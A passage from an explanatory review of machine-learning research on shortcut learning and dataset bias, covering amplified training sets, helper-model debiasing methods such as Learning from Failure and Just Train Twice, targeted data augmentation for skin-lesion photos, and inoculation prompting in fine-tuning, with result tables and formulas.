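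PAWS does the same for paraphrases, with pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 17.7% to 4.9% after training on amplified QQP data, while accuracy on true paraphrases stayed around 95%. Unlike PAWS, the automatic splits showed that the model also missed real duplicates that didn't look like typical ones. Accuracy on duplicates among QQP's own minority examples fell from 80.9% to 27.9%.

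### How many bias-conflicting examples a model needs

Reif and Schwartz removed every bias-conflicting example that a method could find, partly to avoid having to decide how many to remove. This is an extreme choice, because real datasets usually contain some of these examples. The researchers also tested putting back 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% or 70% of the removed examples.

Returning 20% of the removed examples closed about half of the accuracy gap between models trained on the amplified set and models trained on the full set. Further examples helped less, and even with 70% returned, accuracy stayed below that of models trained on the full set. For MultiNLI, 20% is about 16,600 sentence pairs, which is only 5% of the resulting training set but a lot for someone to write.

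Far fewer counterexamples can be enough to correct a single, simple shortcut. In one experiment in *Stable but Wrong* (2026), an image classifier had learned to associate a small patch with cars. Adding the patch changed its predictions for 33.5% of test images of other things. Updating the classifier on 50 relevant counterexamples reduced this to about 10% and raised accuracy on cars from 48.3% to 80.5%. A control update with 50 matched images that lacked the patch achieved less than half of that reduction, so most of the reduction came from the counterexamples. By contrast, the minority examples in MultiNLI probably conflict with many different regularities, each of which needs its own counterexamples.

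Reif and Schwartz draw two conclusions from the shape of the curve. Dataset builders should cover rare patterns, since a few examples help a lot. But more data is not enough, because models still do poorly on minority examples after training on all the available ones. The second conclusion is less certain, since wrong labels on some of the minority examples could also make accuracy level off.

Adding examples that a model gets wrong may not help either. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 pairs from SNLI. They then replaced up to 1,500 pairs with ones the fine-tuned model had misclassified, and repeated the fine-tuning from the start. Average accuracy hardly changed on six difficult out-of-distribution tests (59.6% to 59.4%) and fell from 79.6% to 78.6% on five easier ones. Stacey and colleagues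 warn that such examples may include labelling errors.

### Two debiasing methods that barely helped

Reif and Schwartz also tested two existing debiasing methods on their amplified sets, which is the use they had proposed for them. Self-debiasing gives less weight to examples that are easy for a deliberately biased helper model. Ambiguous filtering keeps only the most ambiguous third of the data, as measured by dataset cartography. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large on minority examples.

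| Training | MultiNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified set | 50.5% | 31.3% |
| Amplified set, self-debiasing | 50.7% | 33.1% |
| Amplified set, ambiguous filtering | 51.4% | 32.5% |
| Full set | 71.9% | 73.5% |

The largest gain was 1.8 points, compared with the 42 points that the full set gains on QQP. This is unsurprising, since both methods work by giving some training examples more influence than others. They can give more weight to an example of a cow on sand, but they can't help if every cow in the training set stands on grass. The result shows that neither method can replace missing counterexamples, which matters to a developer who can't collect any, but either could still work on ordinary datasets, where some bias-conflicting examples remain.

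A method that works at test time might avoid this limitation. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to rewrite each input with the shortcut changed, then takes a weighted average of the main model's predictions for the rewritten versions. The best variant outperformed other test-time methods and came close to fine-tuning on balanced data. However, someone has to describe the shortcut before a model can edit it, and Reif and Schwartz's clusters come without descriptions.

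### Are the hard examples really bias-conflicting?

All three ways of splitting the data use a model to pick the hard examples, but an example can also look hard because its label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often this happens in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos whose validation images people have since relabelled. The labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of the quarter that one standard network misclassified, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

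Text datasets may be no better. *MERGE* (2025) found only 30 inference problems that every tested model got wrong, and annotators had disagreed widely about 66% of them. In one, the premise is that a man and a woman are signing copies of books, and the hypothesis is that two people are signing copies of their latest novel. Three of five annotators called this an entailment, presumably because people mostly sign books they wrote, but nothing in the premise indicates that the book is their latest.

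Reif and Schwartz used no human annotators, so they don't know how many of their bias-conflicting examples are mislabeled. Random errors would lower accuracy after both kinds of training and, if anything, make the drops smaller, but systematic errors could make them larger. If crowd workers often mislabel a certain kind of sentence pair, a model trained on the full set can learn to reproduce their mistake. A model trained on the amplified set has fewer such pairs to learn from, so it would lose accuracy on the test without being less robust.

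The splits based on training dynamics are the most doubtful in this respect. RoBERTa-large got only 19.7% of their test examples right after training on all of WANLI, well below chance for three labels. Wrong labels could explain this score, but so could the selection method, since it picked the examples on which a smaller version of the same model did worst.

The HANS result doesn't have this problem because its sentence pairs were generated from templates, so no model chose them and their labels are reliable. The fall from 56.5% to 2.9% is therefore the best evidence that amplification made the model rely on a real shortcut.

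The 31.8-point drop for minority labels doesn't estimate the effect of a typical bias, because Reif and Schwartz tried 36 settings of their clustering method on SST-2 and kept the one that lowered accuracy most. The drop also doesn't show that minority labels identify bias better than the other two methods do, since those had no comparable search. The search was still a reasonable way to create a hard test, and they didn't tune the settings on the four main datasets.

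The clustering also varies with the random seed. On SST-2, three complete repetitions gave an average drop of 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 5.9. The main experiments used one clustering per dataset and repeated only the fine-tuning, so the small standard deviations reported there don't include this variation. Some test sets are also small, with fewer than 700 examples for WANLI.

It's also unclear how well the splits identify robust models and methods. After training on amplified data, DeBERTa-large scored 3.6 to 12.3 points higher than RoBERTa-large on all twelve combinations of dataset and splitting method. But it also scored higher on all four ordinary tests, so the splits ranked the two models in the same order as those tests. Stronger evidence for the splits would be a method that looks no better than others on ordinary tests, does well after amplified training, and then proves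 more robust on data from elsewhere.

### Newer models on similar tests

There seem to be no published results for models from 2025 or 2026 on these splits. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) reports the closest later experiment. It fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MultiNLI, then trained it further on sentence pairs written by another copy of the model. In one version of this added data, every entailment had a hypothesis that used only words from the premise, and no other pair did. As training went on, accuracy on the corresponding non-entailments in HANS fell towards zero.

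Unselected synthetic data did not consistently have this effect, although it also contained the bias. Entailments made up about 92% of its pairs with complete word overlap, compared with 90% in MultiNLI. In the deliberately biased set, they made up 100%, and complete overlap was also much more common, at a third of all pairs compared with less than 1% in MultiNLI. The experiment doesn't separate these two changes, so the missing counterexamples may not be the only cause of the collapse.

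Somewhat newer models still learn this shortcut from ordinary training data. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MultiNLI. Both scored at least 92% on MultiNLI, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailments in HANS. RoBERTa-large had scored 56.5% after training on the full dataset, so a newer and larger model is not necessarily more robust after fine-tuning.

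Stacey and colleagues used a wider range of tests and found that newer models do better. They compared RoBERTa and DeBERTa models trained on all of SNLI with three commercial language models fine-tuned on only 10,000 examples. The older models averaged 42% to 48% on six difficult out-of-distribution tests, and the newer ones averaged 59% to 66%. Stacey and colleagues argue that models like RoBERTa are no longer suitable baselines. This is a reason to repeat Reif and Schwartz's experiments before assuming that current models would fail as badly.

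Reif and Schwartz also did not test few-shot use, in which a model receives a handful of examples in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. They expected it to be less sensitive to dataset bias, and the results of Stacey and colleagues fit this expectation. On the same six tests, fine-tuning on SNLI lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini from 64.8% with prompting alone to 59.6%, and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 76.9% to 65.9%. Many developers now prompt a model instead of fine-tuning it, and they may learn little about how robust their system is from an amplified training set.

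### Adding an artefact at random

*Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2025) also describes its method as inserting bias into training data, but the method has the opposite effect on the correlation. The task is to classify photos of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In some photos, the camera equipment leaves a dark frame around the lesion. In a sample of about 4,000 hand-labelled photos, 5.2% of the benign lesions and 26% of the malignant ones had such a frame, so a network can learn to treat the frame as a sign of cancer.

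Removing frames, rulers or hair from a photo is difficult and can leave traces that are themselves informative. Pasting them in is easier. During training, the method adds a frame to each photo with probability $p$, whatever its label. If a share $a$ of a class had frames before, the new share is

$$a' = a+(1-a)\,p$$

With $p=0.5$, frames appear in 53% of benign photos and 63% of malignant ones. This makes them 1.2 times as common in malignant photos as in benign ones, down from five times. If the classes are the same size, the chance that a framed photo shows a malignant lesion falls from 83% to 55%.

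The artefact is now much more common but predicts the label much less reliably. In the terms used for other debiasing methods, this is balancing by adding counterexamples. Reif and Schwartz do the reverse by removing the bias-conflicting examples, which leaves the spurious features about as common as before but makes them better predictors of the label.

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues measured reliance on frames by adding one to every test photo and counting how many predictions switched class. They used different frames for training and testing. The table compares ordinary training with training at $p=0.5$. The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

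| Network | Predictions that switched | F1, original photos | F1, frame added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 25.6% → 0.7% | 88.2% → 88.2% | 51.9% → 87.1% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 6.7% → 4.1% | 86.6% → 79.1% | 73.8% → 73.2% |
| Vision Transformer | 66.6% → 2.1% | 88.9% → 90.2% | 32.2% → 86.9% |

For two of the three networks, the method nearly eliminated the effect of an added frame without hurting performance on the original photos. Fewer predictions switched for the third, EfficientNet, but it became less accurate on the original photos and no more accurate on framed ones. At $p=1$, every training photo had a frame, so EfficientNet was never trained on unframed ones, and its F1 on the original photos fell further, to 73.0%.

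The other two artefacts they tested had weaker effects even before this training. In a set of portraits, glasses were almost eight times as common among men as among women, and adding them switched 2.3% to 7.8% of a network's gender predictions. Training at $p=0.5$ reduced this to between 1.4% and 2.4%. With rulers in the skin photos, the Vision Transformer's switched predictions fell from 2.5% to 0.5%, but its F1 on the original photos also fell, from 88.9% to 80.3%. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues call the increase in errors negligible, and in many of their results it is, but not in this one.

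Counting artefacts in a sample can also mislead a developer about which kind of error to expect. Rulers were somewhat more common in the malignant photos of the labelled sample, yet adding one mostly switched predictions from malignant to benign. This may be because the labelled sample came partly from an older collection.

Like deletion, the method requires someone to identify the artefact first. The test also used pasted frames, as training did, so a network could do well by learning to ignore pasted frames while still treating real ones as a sign of cancer. Accuracy on benign lesions photographed with a real frame would show whether this happened, but the published results don't include it.

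## Experiments that amplify the bias in a helper model

Most helper methods are meant for biases that nobody has identified, unlike pasting frames onto skin photos, which targets a known bias. They train the main model mostly on the examples that a biased helper gets wrong, such as photos of cows on sand. After training, developers discard the helper.

A helper that also learns the animals' shapes will classify some cows on sand correctly, and those photos will get too little weight. Several researchers therefore amplify the helper's bias.

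### The loss and the weights in Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues based their method, Learning from Failure, on how the loss changes during training. On digits whose colour nearly always matched the class, the loss on bias-aligned examples soon fell to about zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and started to fall only later. They therefore train the helper with a loss that reinforces whatever it learns early, called generalised cross-entropy:

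$$\frac{1-p^{q}}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the helper assigns to the correct label, and $q$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the amplification. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p$. The formula's gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so examples with a low $p$ lose most of their influence.

For example, under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the helper's score for the correct label has magnitude $1-p$, which is 0.19 for an easy example with $p=0.81$ and 0.96 for a hard one with $p=0.04$. With $q=0.5$, the new loss multiplies these values by 0.9 and 0.2, which makes them about equal, at 0.17 and 0.19. Since easy examples are far more numerous, they now dominate the helper's training.

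The main model trains at the same time, with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but the method multiplies its loss on each example by

$$W=\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{helper}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{helper}}+\text{CE}_{\text{main}}}$$

The weight is one half when the two models do equally well on an example and approaches 1 when the helper does much worse. The table compares two possible helpers, assuming the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 on every example.

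| Helper | $p$, aligned | $p$, conflicting | $W$, aligned | $W$, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly biased | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Weakly biased | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

A conflicting example gets seven times the weight of an aligned one with the strongly biased helper, but only about one and a half times with the weakly biased helper.

For the 1,000 animal photos, this difference changes which classifier is better. With the strongly biased helper, the 50 conflicting photos carry 27% of the total weight. The background classifier's weighted accuracy is therefore only 73%, lower than the shape classifier's 85%. With the weakly biased helper, the conflicting photos carry about 8% of the weight, and the background classifier is still more accurate, at 92%.

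Nam and colleagues tested whether amplification helps by training the helper with ordinary cross-entropy instead. They used coloured digits and Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in which each kind of object usually has its own kind of image damage, such as blur. In both datasets, 1% of the training examples were bias-conflicting. The table gives accuracy on test sets where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

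| Training | Coloured digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.3% | 22.7% |
| With an ordinary helper | 49.9% | 25.2% |
| With an amplified helper | 74.0% | 41.4% |

Almost all of the improvement depended on the amplification. On the coloured digits, the main model was about 80% accurate on both aligned and conflicting examples, so it did worse on the aligned ones than a model trained the standard way, which classified 100% of them correctly.

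### Helpers for text

For language tasks, a common way to use a helper is a product of experts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, multiply the two models' probabilities for each label, rescale the results to add up to 1, and compute the loss on this product:

$$\hat p\propto p_{\text{main}}\cdot p_{\text{helper}}$$

Only the main model learns from this loss, because the helper's weights stay fixed. When the helper is already confident of the correct label, the product is usually close to correct, so the main model gets only a small update. For example, suppose there are two labels and the main model gives the correct one a probability of 0.7. Combined with the strongly biased helper from the table, the product gives the correct label 0.98 on an aligned example and 0.11 on a conflicting one. The size of the gradient on the main model's score for the correct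 label is one minus these values, or 0.02 against 0.89. This ratio of about forty to one is much larger than the one in Learning from Failure.

Multiplying the probabilities makes sense if the biased feature and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues also tested a case where they are not. They added a token to the start of MultiNLI hypotheses that usually indicated the label, and a second token at the end that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the helper's predictions. On those examples, the main model without the helper gave the label suggested by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%. A variant that learns how much weight to give the helper's predictions on each example avoided this overcorrection, giving that label an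 average probability of 34.5%.

Clark and colleagues had to know the bias, because they built each helper to use only the biased features. Two papers from 2020 remove this requirement. *Learning from others' mistakes*, by Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, uses a helper too small to learn much beyond shortcuts, a version of BERT with 4 million parameters instead of 110 million. In 43% of the 1,000 training examples on which the helper was most confidently wrong, it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment for sentences with many words in common. The helper had learned the two best-known biases in MultiNLI, although nobody had specified either.

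The table gives accuracy in per cent on MultiNLI and on HANS, whose sentence pairs all have high word overlap.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailments | HANS, non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small helper alone | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| BERT, standard training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| BERT, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |

The product of experts raised accuracy on non-entailments by 30 points but lowered it on entailments by 17, so the average gain over both halves of HANS was only about 6 points. Part of the improvement on non-entailments therefore comes from the model predicting entailment less often when words overlap, whether or not entailment is correct. Adding the ordinary loss reduced both the gain on non-entailments and the drop on entailments.

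*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) presents self-debiasing, which trains a helper of the same size as the main model on very little data. For MultiNLI, the helper makes three passes over 2,000 of the 392,000 examples, which is enough to learn shortcuts and little else. Training the main model in a product of experts with this helper, one of several methods tested, raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.5%, slightly above the 67.9% achieved with a helper designed around word overlap. It also lowered MultiNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 80.7%.

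The trade-off was larger for detecting duplicate questions. On PAWS, the F1 score for non-duplicates with high word overlap rose from 17.6 to 69.4, but on ordinary Quora questions the F1 score for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 77.4. A method that only makes the main model less confident on examples that are easy for the helper kept MultiNLI accuracy at 83.9% and still reached 67.7% on HANS.

A separate helper may not be necessary. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) derive the helper from the main model's shallow layers and train both together. They report better out-of-distribution results than other debiasing methods on two of three tasks.

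### Training the same model twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, also do without a special loss. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new model on the full dataset, with each example in the error set repeated many times.

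The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. Unlike the other methods, Group DRO needs a group label for every training example.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
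| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Liu and colleagues stop the first model early, before it has learned the exceptions, which has much the same effect as amplifying its bias. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Nam and colleagues, whose method barely worked with an ordinary helper. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' method worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes, and worse with fewer or more.

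The error set is a crude approximation of the bias-conflicting examples. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. Waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned, were also overrepresented, probably because only 23% of the training photos show waterbirds. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's success comes from correcting class imbalance. On CivilComments, balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO.

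Liu and colleagues also replaced every photo in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the groups' proportions, much as balancing does, rather than by finding especially instructive photos.

### Keeping the helper from learning the exceptions

A helper that trains long enough memorises the bias-conflicting examples and no longer gets them wrong. The most direct remedy is to remove them from its training data, which *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* does with BiasEnsemble. This method trains five networks for 500 steps each, compared with 50,000 for the main model, and keeps an example if at least three of the networks give its correct label a probability of at least 0.99. The helper then trains on the kept examples, while the main model trains on the full dataset.

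In a controlled test of how much the exceptions matter, the researchers used known bias labels to remove chosen shares of the helper's data. They then trained the main model with Learning from Failure, using an ordinary loss for the helper. The spurious feature was gender in BFFHQ, a set of portraits labelled young or old, and fur colour in Dogs & Cats. Conflicting examples made up 1% of the original data.

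| Aligned kept | Conflicting kept | Coloured digits | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Removing four fifths of the conflicting examples from the helper's data raised the main model's accuracy by 17 to 26 points. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers removed the same share of aligned examples, because the helper then had too little data to learn the bias well. BiasEnsemble, which filters without bias labels, kept 92% of the aligned examples and 24% of the conflicting ones in BFFHQ. It raised accuracy from 69.2% with plain Learning from Failure to 75.1%.

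Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, leave the exceptions in the data but give the training process another way to fit them. Their method, BAM, trains the helper to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\;y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the network's list of scores for the labels, and $b_i$ is a list of adjustable numbers used only for example $i$. For a cow on sand, training can lower the loss faster by raising the entry for "cow" in $b_i$ than by teaching the network to recognise the cow's shape, so the network learns little from that photo. The network quickly learns to label a cow on grass, so $b_i$ stays small for that photo. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much these numbers can lower the loss in place of the network. After this stage, the method drops the adjustable numbers, collects the examples the network gets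 wrong, and continues training the same network with those examples repeated.

BAM's main advantage is that it matters less how long the helper is trained. After 120 passes on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.9% without the extra numbers and 88.5% with $\lambda=70$. When the training length was tuned, the gap was smaller, with 87.1% without the extra numbers and 90.2% with the best $\lambda$. Li and colleagues also ran Just Train Twice themselves, and BAM did better on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 4.8 points. Amplification may not explain the whole difference, since continuing to train the same network also gave better results than starting a new one.

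*Diffusing DeBias*, by Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), trains the helper on generated images instead of real photos. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, first learns to produce images of each class. When at least 95% of a class shares a spurious feature, most of the generated images show it too. The helper trains on 1,000 generated images per class, so it can't memorise the real photos that lack the feature. The researchers then run the helper on the real training photos and use its losses either to weight examples for the main model, as in Learning from Failure, or to assign groups for group DRO.

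On Waterbirds, the first version reached 91.6% worst-group accuracy, about the same as group DRO with true group labels (91.4%). On the bias-conflicting test portraits in BFFHQ, the second version scored 74.7%, compared with 63.0% for Learning from Failure and 60.1% for standard training. Ciranni and colleagues also report that the helper distinguished aligned from conflicting training photos with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. These two figures are hard to interpret, since labeling every photo as aligned would be 95% accurate on Waterbirds and 99.5% accurate on BFFHQ. The method also requires a lot of computation. Training the diffusion model on the 19,200 BFFHQ portraits took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, even at 64 by 64 pixels.

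### How biased should the helper be?

A more biased helper separates the examples better, but the most extreme helper does not necessarily give the best weights. Do, Nguyen and colleagues work out what the weights should be in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, published in 2024. If the label has probability $p(y\mid b)$ given the biased feature $b$, then weighting each example by

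$$\frac{1}{p(y\mid b)}$$

cancels the correlation between the two. In the animal photos, 95% of those with grass show a cow and 5% show a camel. The weights are therefore about 1.05 for a cow on grass and 20 for a camel on grass, and the two groups end up with equal total weight. This is ordinary balancing, except that it uses the helper's probabilities in place of group labels.

By this reasoning, the ideal helper's probabilities match how often the background is right, as they do for the strongly biased helper in the example, at 0.95 and 0.05. A helper that gave a camel on grass a probability of 0.001 would produce a weight of 1,000, so Do and colleagues cap the weights. On coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting examples, a cap of 200 worked best, which is close to the true ratio of 199 aligned examples to one conflicting one. A developer who doesn't know the strength of the bias can't set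 the cap this way. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the cap and the length of the helper's training are hard to choose in practice.

### Milder biases and stronger baselines

Most of these experiments use extreme biases, where only 0.5% to 1% of examples conflict with the bias. The benefit is much smaller when 5% do. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Its last column shows BiasEnsemble on BFFHQ and the method of Do and colleagues on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair.

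| Dataset | Conflicting examples | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 55.6 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 82.9 | 79.8 | 85.5 |
| CelebA | 0.5% | 77.4 | 77.8 | 87.5 |
| CelebA | 5% | 86.4 | 80.2 | 87.4 |

With 5% conflicting examples, Learning from Failure did worse than standard training on both datasets, probably because the helper saw enough of these examples to learn part of the intended task, so its errors no longer picked them out. On BFFHQ, removing suspected conflicting examples from the helper's data was enough to bring accuracy back above standard training, which supports this explanation. But even the later methods gained only one to three points at 5%, compared with 10 to 12 at 0.5%.

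Many real biases are even milder. In MultiNLI, about a quarter of the pairs with a negation word are not contradictions. Li and colleagues ran Just Train Twice on that dataset and got a worst-group accuracy of 68.1%, almost the same as the 67.9% they list for standard training and well below the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues had reported for the same method. BAM reached 71.2%.

Some of the reported gains also depend on a weak baseline. Nam and colleagues created BAR, a dataset of photos of six actions. The training photos show each action in a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test photos show the actions in other places. Learning from Failure raised their accuracy from 51.9% with standard training to 63.0%. Do and colleagues got a similar 62.1% with Learning from Failure, but 68.5% with standard training. Ciranni and colleagues list the older 51.9% baseline beside their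 own best result of 72.8%. Against the 68.5% baseline, their improvement would be about 4 percentage points instead of 21, although the two papers' training settings may differ.

### Wrong labels look like exceptions

A helper can get an example wrong because the example conflicts with the bias or because its label is wrong, and the methods treat both cases alike. Two of the amplification techniques, generalised cross-entropy and BAM's per-example numbers, began as ways to keep a network from fitting wrong labels. Helper methods use them to find examples that the network has not fitted, and then give those examples extra weight.

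In the animal photo example, suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over all groups, and the helper uses only the background. It would misclassify about 47 correctly labelled photos that conflict with the bias, and about 47 ordinary photos with wrong labels, such as a cow on grass labelled "camel". Because half of the error set would be mislabelled, the animal's shape would match the given label only half the time, and upweighting these photos would teach the main model little about shape.

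Guo's study of ImageNet showed that real datasets can have enough wrong labels for this to matter. Ciranni and colleagues add a filter that counts an example as conflicting only if the helper misclassifies it with an unusually high loss. The filter helped on BFFHQ, where the bias is extreme, but it would not remove a clear photo of a cow on grass labelled "camel", because the helper would confidently predict "cow" and the loss would be high.

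### No exceptions, or the wrong shortcut

Weighting can't help if the training set has no bias-conflicting examples. This is why self-debiasing gained so little on the amplified sets of Reif and Schwartz. Sanh and colleagues saw the same effect when they added a token to MultiNLI hypotheses as a clue to the label. The product of experts was more robust than standard training when the token indicated the correct label in most training examples, but its accuracy also dropped as that share approached 100%.

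Reweighting can also fail when the bias doesn't identify a single answer. Clark and colleagues added a token that ruled out one of the three labels in 97% of examples. A helper that relied on this token gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so nearly all of them got the same weight and the bias remained.

The design also assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. If it is harder, standard training may not rely on it, as Nam and colleagues found for networks that classified colour, but adding a helper could cause the main model to do so. Suppose the helper learned the animals' shapes and misclassified the 15% of photos in which shape is unclear. The background indicates the correct animal in 95% of those photos, so the main model would learn to rely on the background from the examples meant to prevent this. The one direct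 check on data without a planted bias found no such harm. On ordinary CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of objects, Ciranni and colleagues' method scored 84.2% and standard training 83.3%.

When a dataset has several biases, different helper models may learn different ones. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, networks that differed only in their random starting weights used different cues for gender, such as the lips or the hairstyle. Results therefore varied more between runs when filtering used one network instead of five. On Dogs & Cats, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.6 points with one network and 1.1 with five.

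A helper that captures several biases at once also marks more examples as easy, which leaves the main model with less data to learn from. Utama and colleagues think this explains part of the drop in performance on ordinary test data, and they reduced the drop by gradually restoring the weight of easy examples during training. When they restored the full weight by the end of training, the main model went back to using shortcuts.

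Covering several biases can still be worthwhile. Utama and colleagues also tested their MultiNLI models on four other inference datasets. A model debiased only against word overlap did slightly worse than standard training on two of them, while the self-debiased model did better than standard training on all four, by 1.1 points on average.

### Tuning without group labels

Helper methods don't need group labels for training, but most need them to choose settings such as how long to train the helper. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of tuning for average accuracy on the validation set instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

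| Method | Dataset | Tuned for average accuracy | Tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | Waterbirds | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| Learning from Failure | CelebA | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds | 62.5% | 86.7% |
| Just Train Twice | CelebA | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels, both methods did worse than standard training with group-based tuning, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. But with only 119 labelled validation photos, Just Train Twice still scored 86.9% on Waterbirds, falling to 76.0% with half as many. Someone must still know which bias to label, so these methods are less useful against unknown biases.

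Li and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs only class labels. It stops training when the average difference in accuracy between classes is smallest:

$$\text{ClassDiff}=\frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\text{Acc}_i-\text{Acc}_j\big|$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With this rule, BAM's worst-group accuracy was 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.2% when they tuned with group labels, and 80.1% on CelebA, compared with 83.5%.

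Li and colleagues prove that if all groups have similar accuracy, so do all classes, but classes can have similar accuracy even when groups do not. On the animal photos, the background classifier gets 95% of cows and 95% of camels right, so its ClassDiff is zero even though its worst-group accuracy is also zero. The rule probably works on Waterbirds and CelebA because their classes are uneven in size, so a model that relies on the bias also does worse on the rarer class. Li and colleagues found that a low ClassDiff went with high worst-group accuracy in every dataset they tried, including artificial ones with varied class and group sizes, as long as ClassDiff did not just fluctuate around one value. It might fluctuate that way in a dataset as symmetrical as the animal photos.

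## Fine-tuning experiments that state the bias in the prompt

Language models much larger than BERT still learn shortcuts during fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) put a marker at the start of every negative film review in a training set and left the positive reviews unmarked. A Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters classified about 87% of reviews correctly before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the marked set, it scored about 51% on a test set where the marker was unrelated to the verdict. The model had learned to rely on the marker, even though the wording of the reviews still revealed the verdict.

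Sun and Troitskii also fine-tuned three models, the largest with seven billion parameters, on four datasets with natural shortcuts, including MultiNLI and CivilComments. They then discarded the smaller components of the weight change from fine-tuning, which narrowed the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. With the planted marker, the method worked only by undoing the fine-tuning.

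*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) examines a naturally occurring shortcut in extracting patients' drug use from clinical notes. Without fine-tuning, Llama 70B had a false positive rate of 66% on notes that recorded drinking and 29% on notes that did not. A fine-tuned Llama 8B had lower rates, 32% and 12%, but its false positives were still more than twice as common on notes that recorded drinking. These models are well behind the strongest ones of 2026, which may behave differently.

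### Asking for the biased behaviour during training

Two research groups independently proposed a remedy that leaves the biased training answers unchanged. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add a sentence requesting or describing the biased behaviour to each training prompt, fine-tune the model, and leave the sentence out at test time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, tested the idea on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 later answered in English but still often used capitals.

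Wichers and colleagues think this works because, if a model already behaves in the biased way when the prompt asks it to, it can fit the training answers without learning to behave that way by default.

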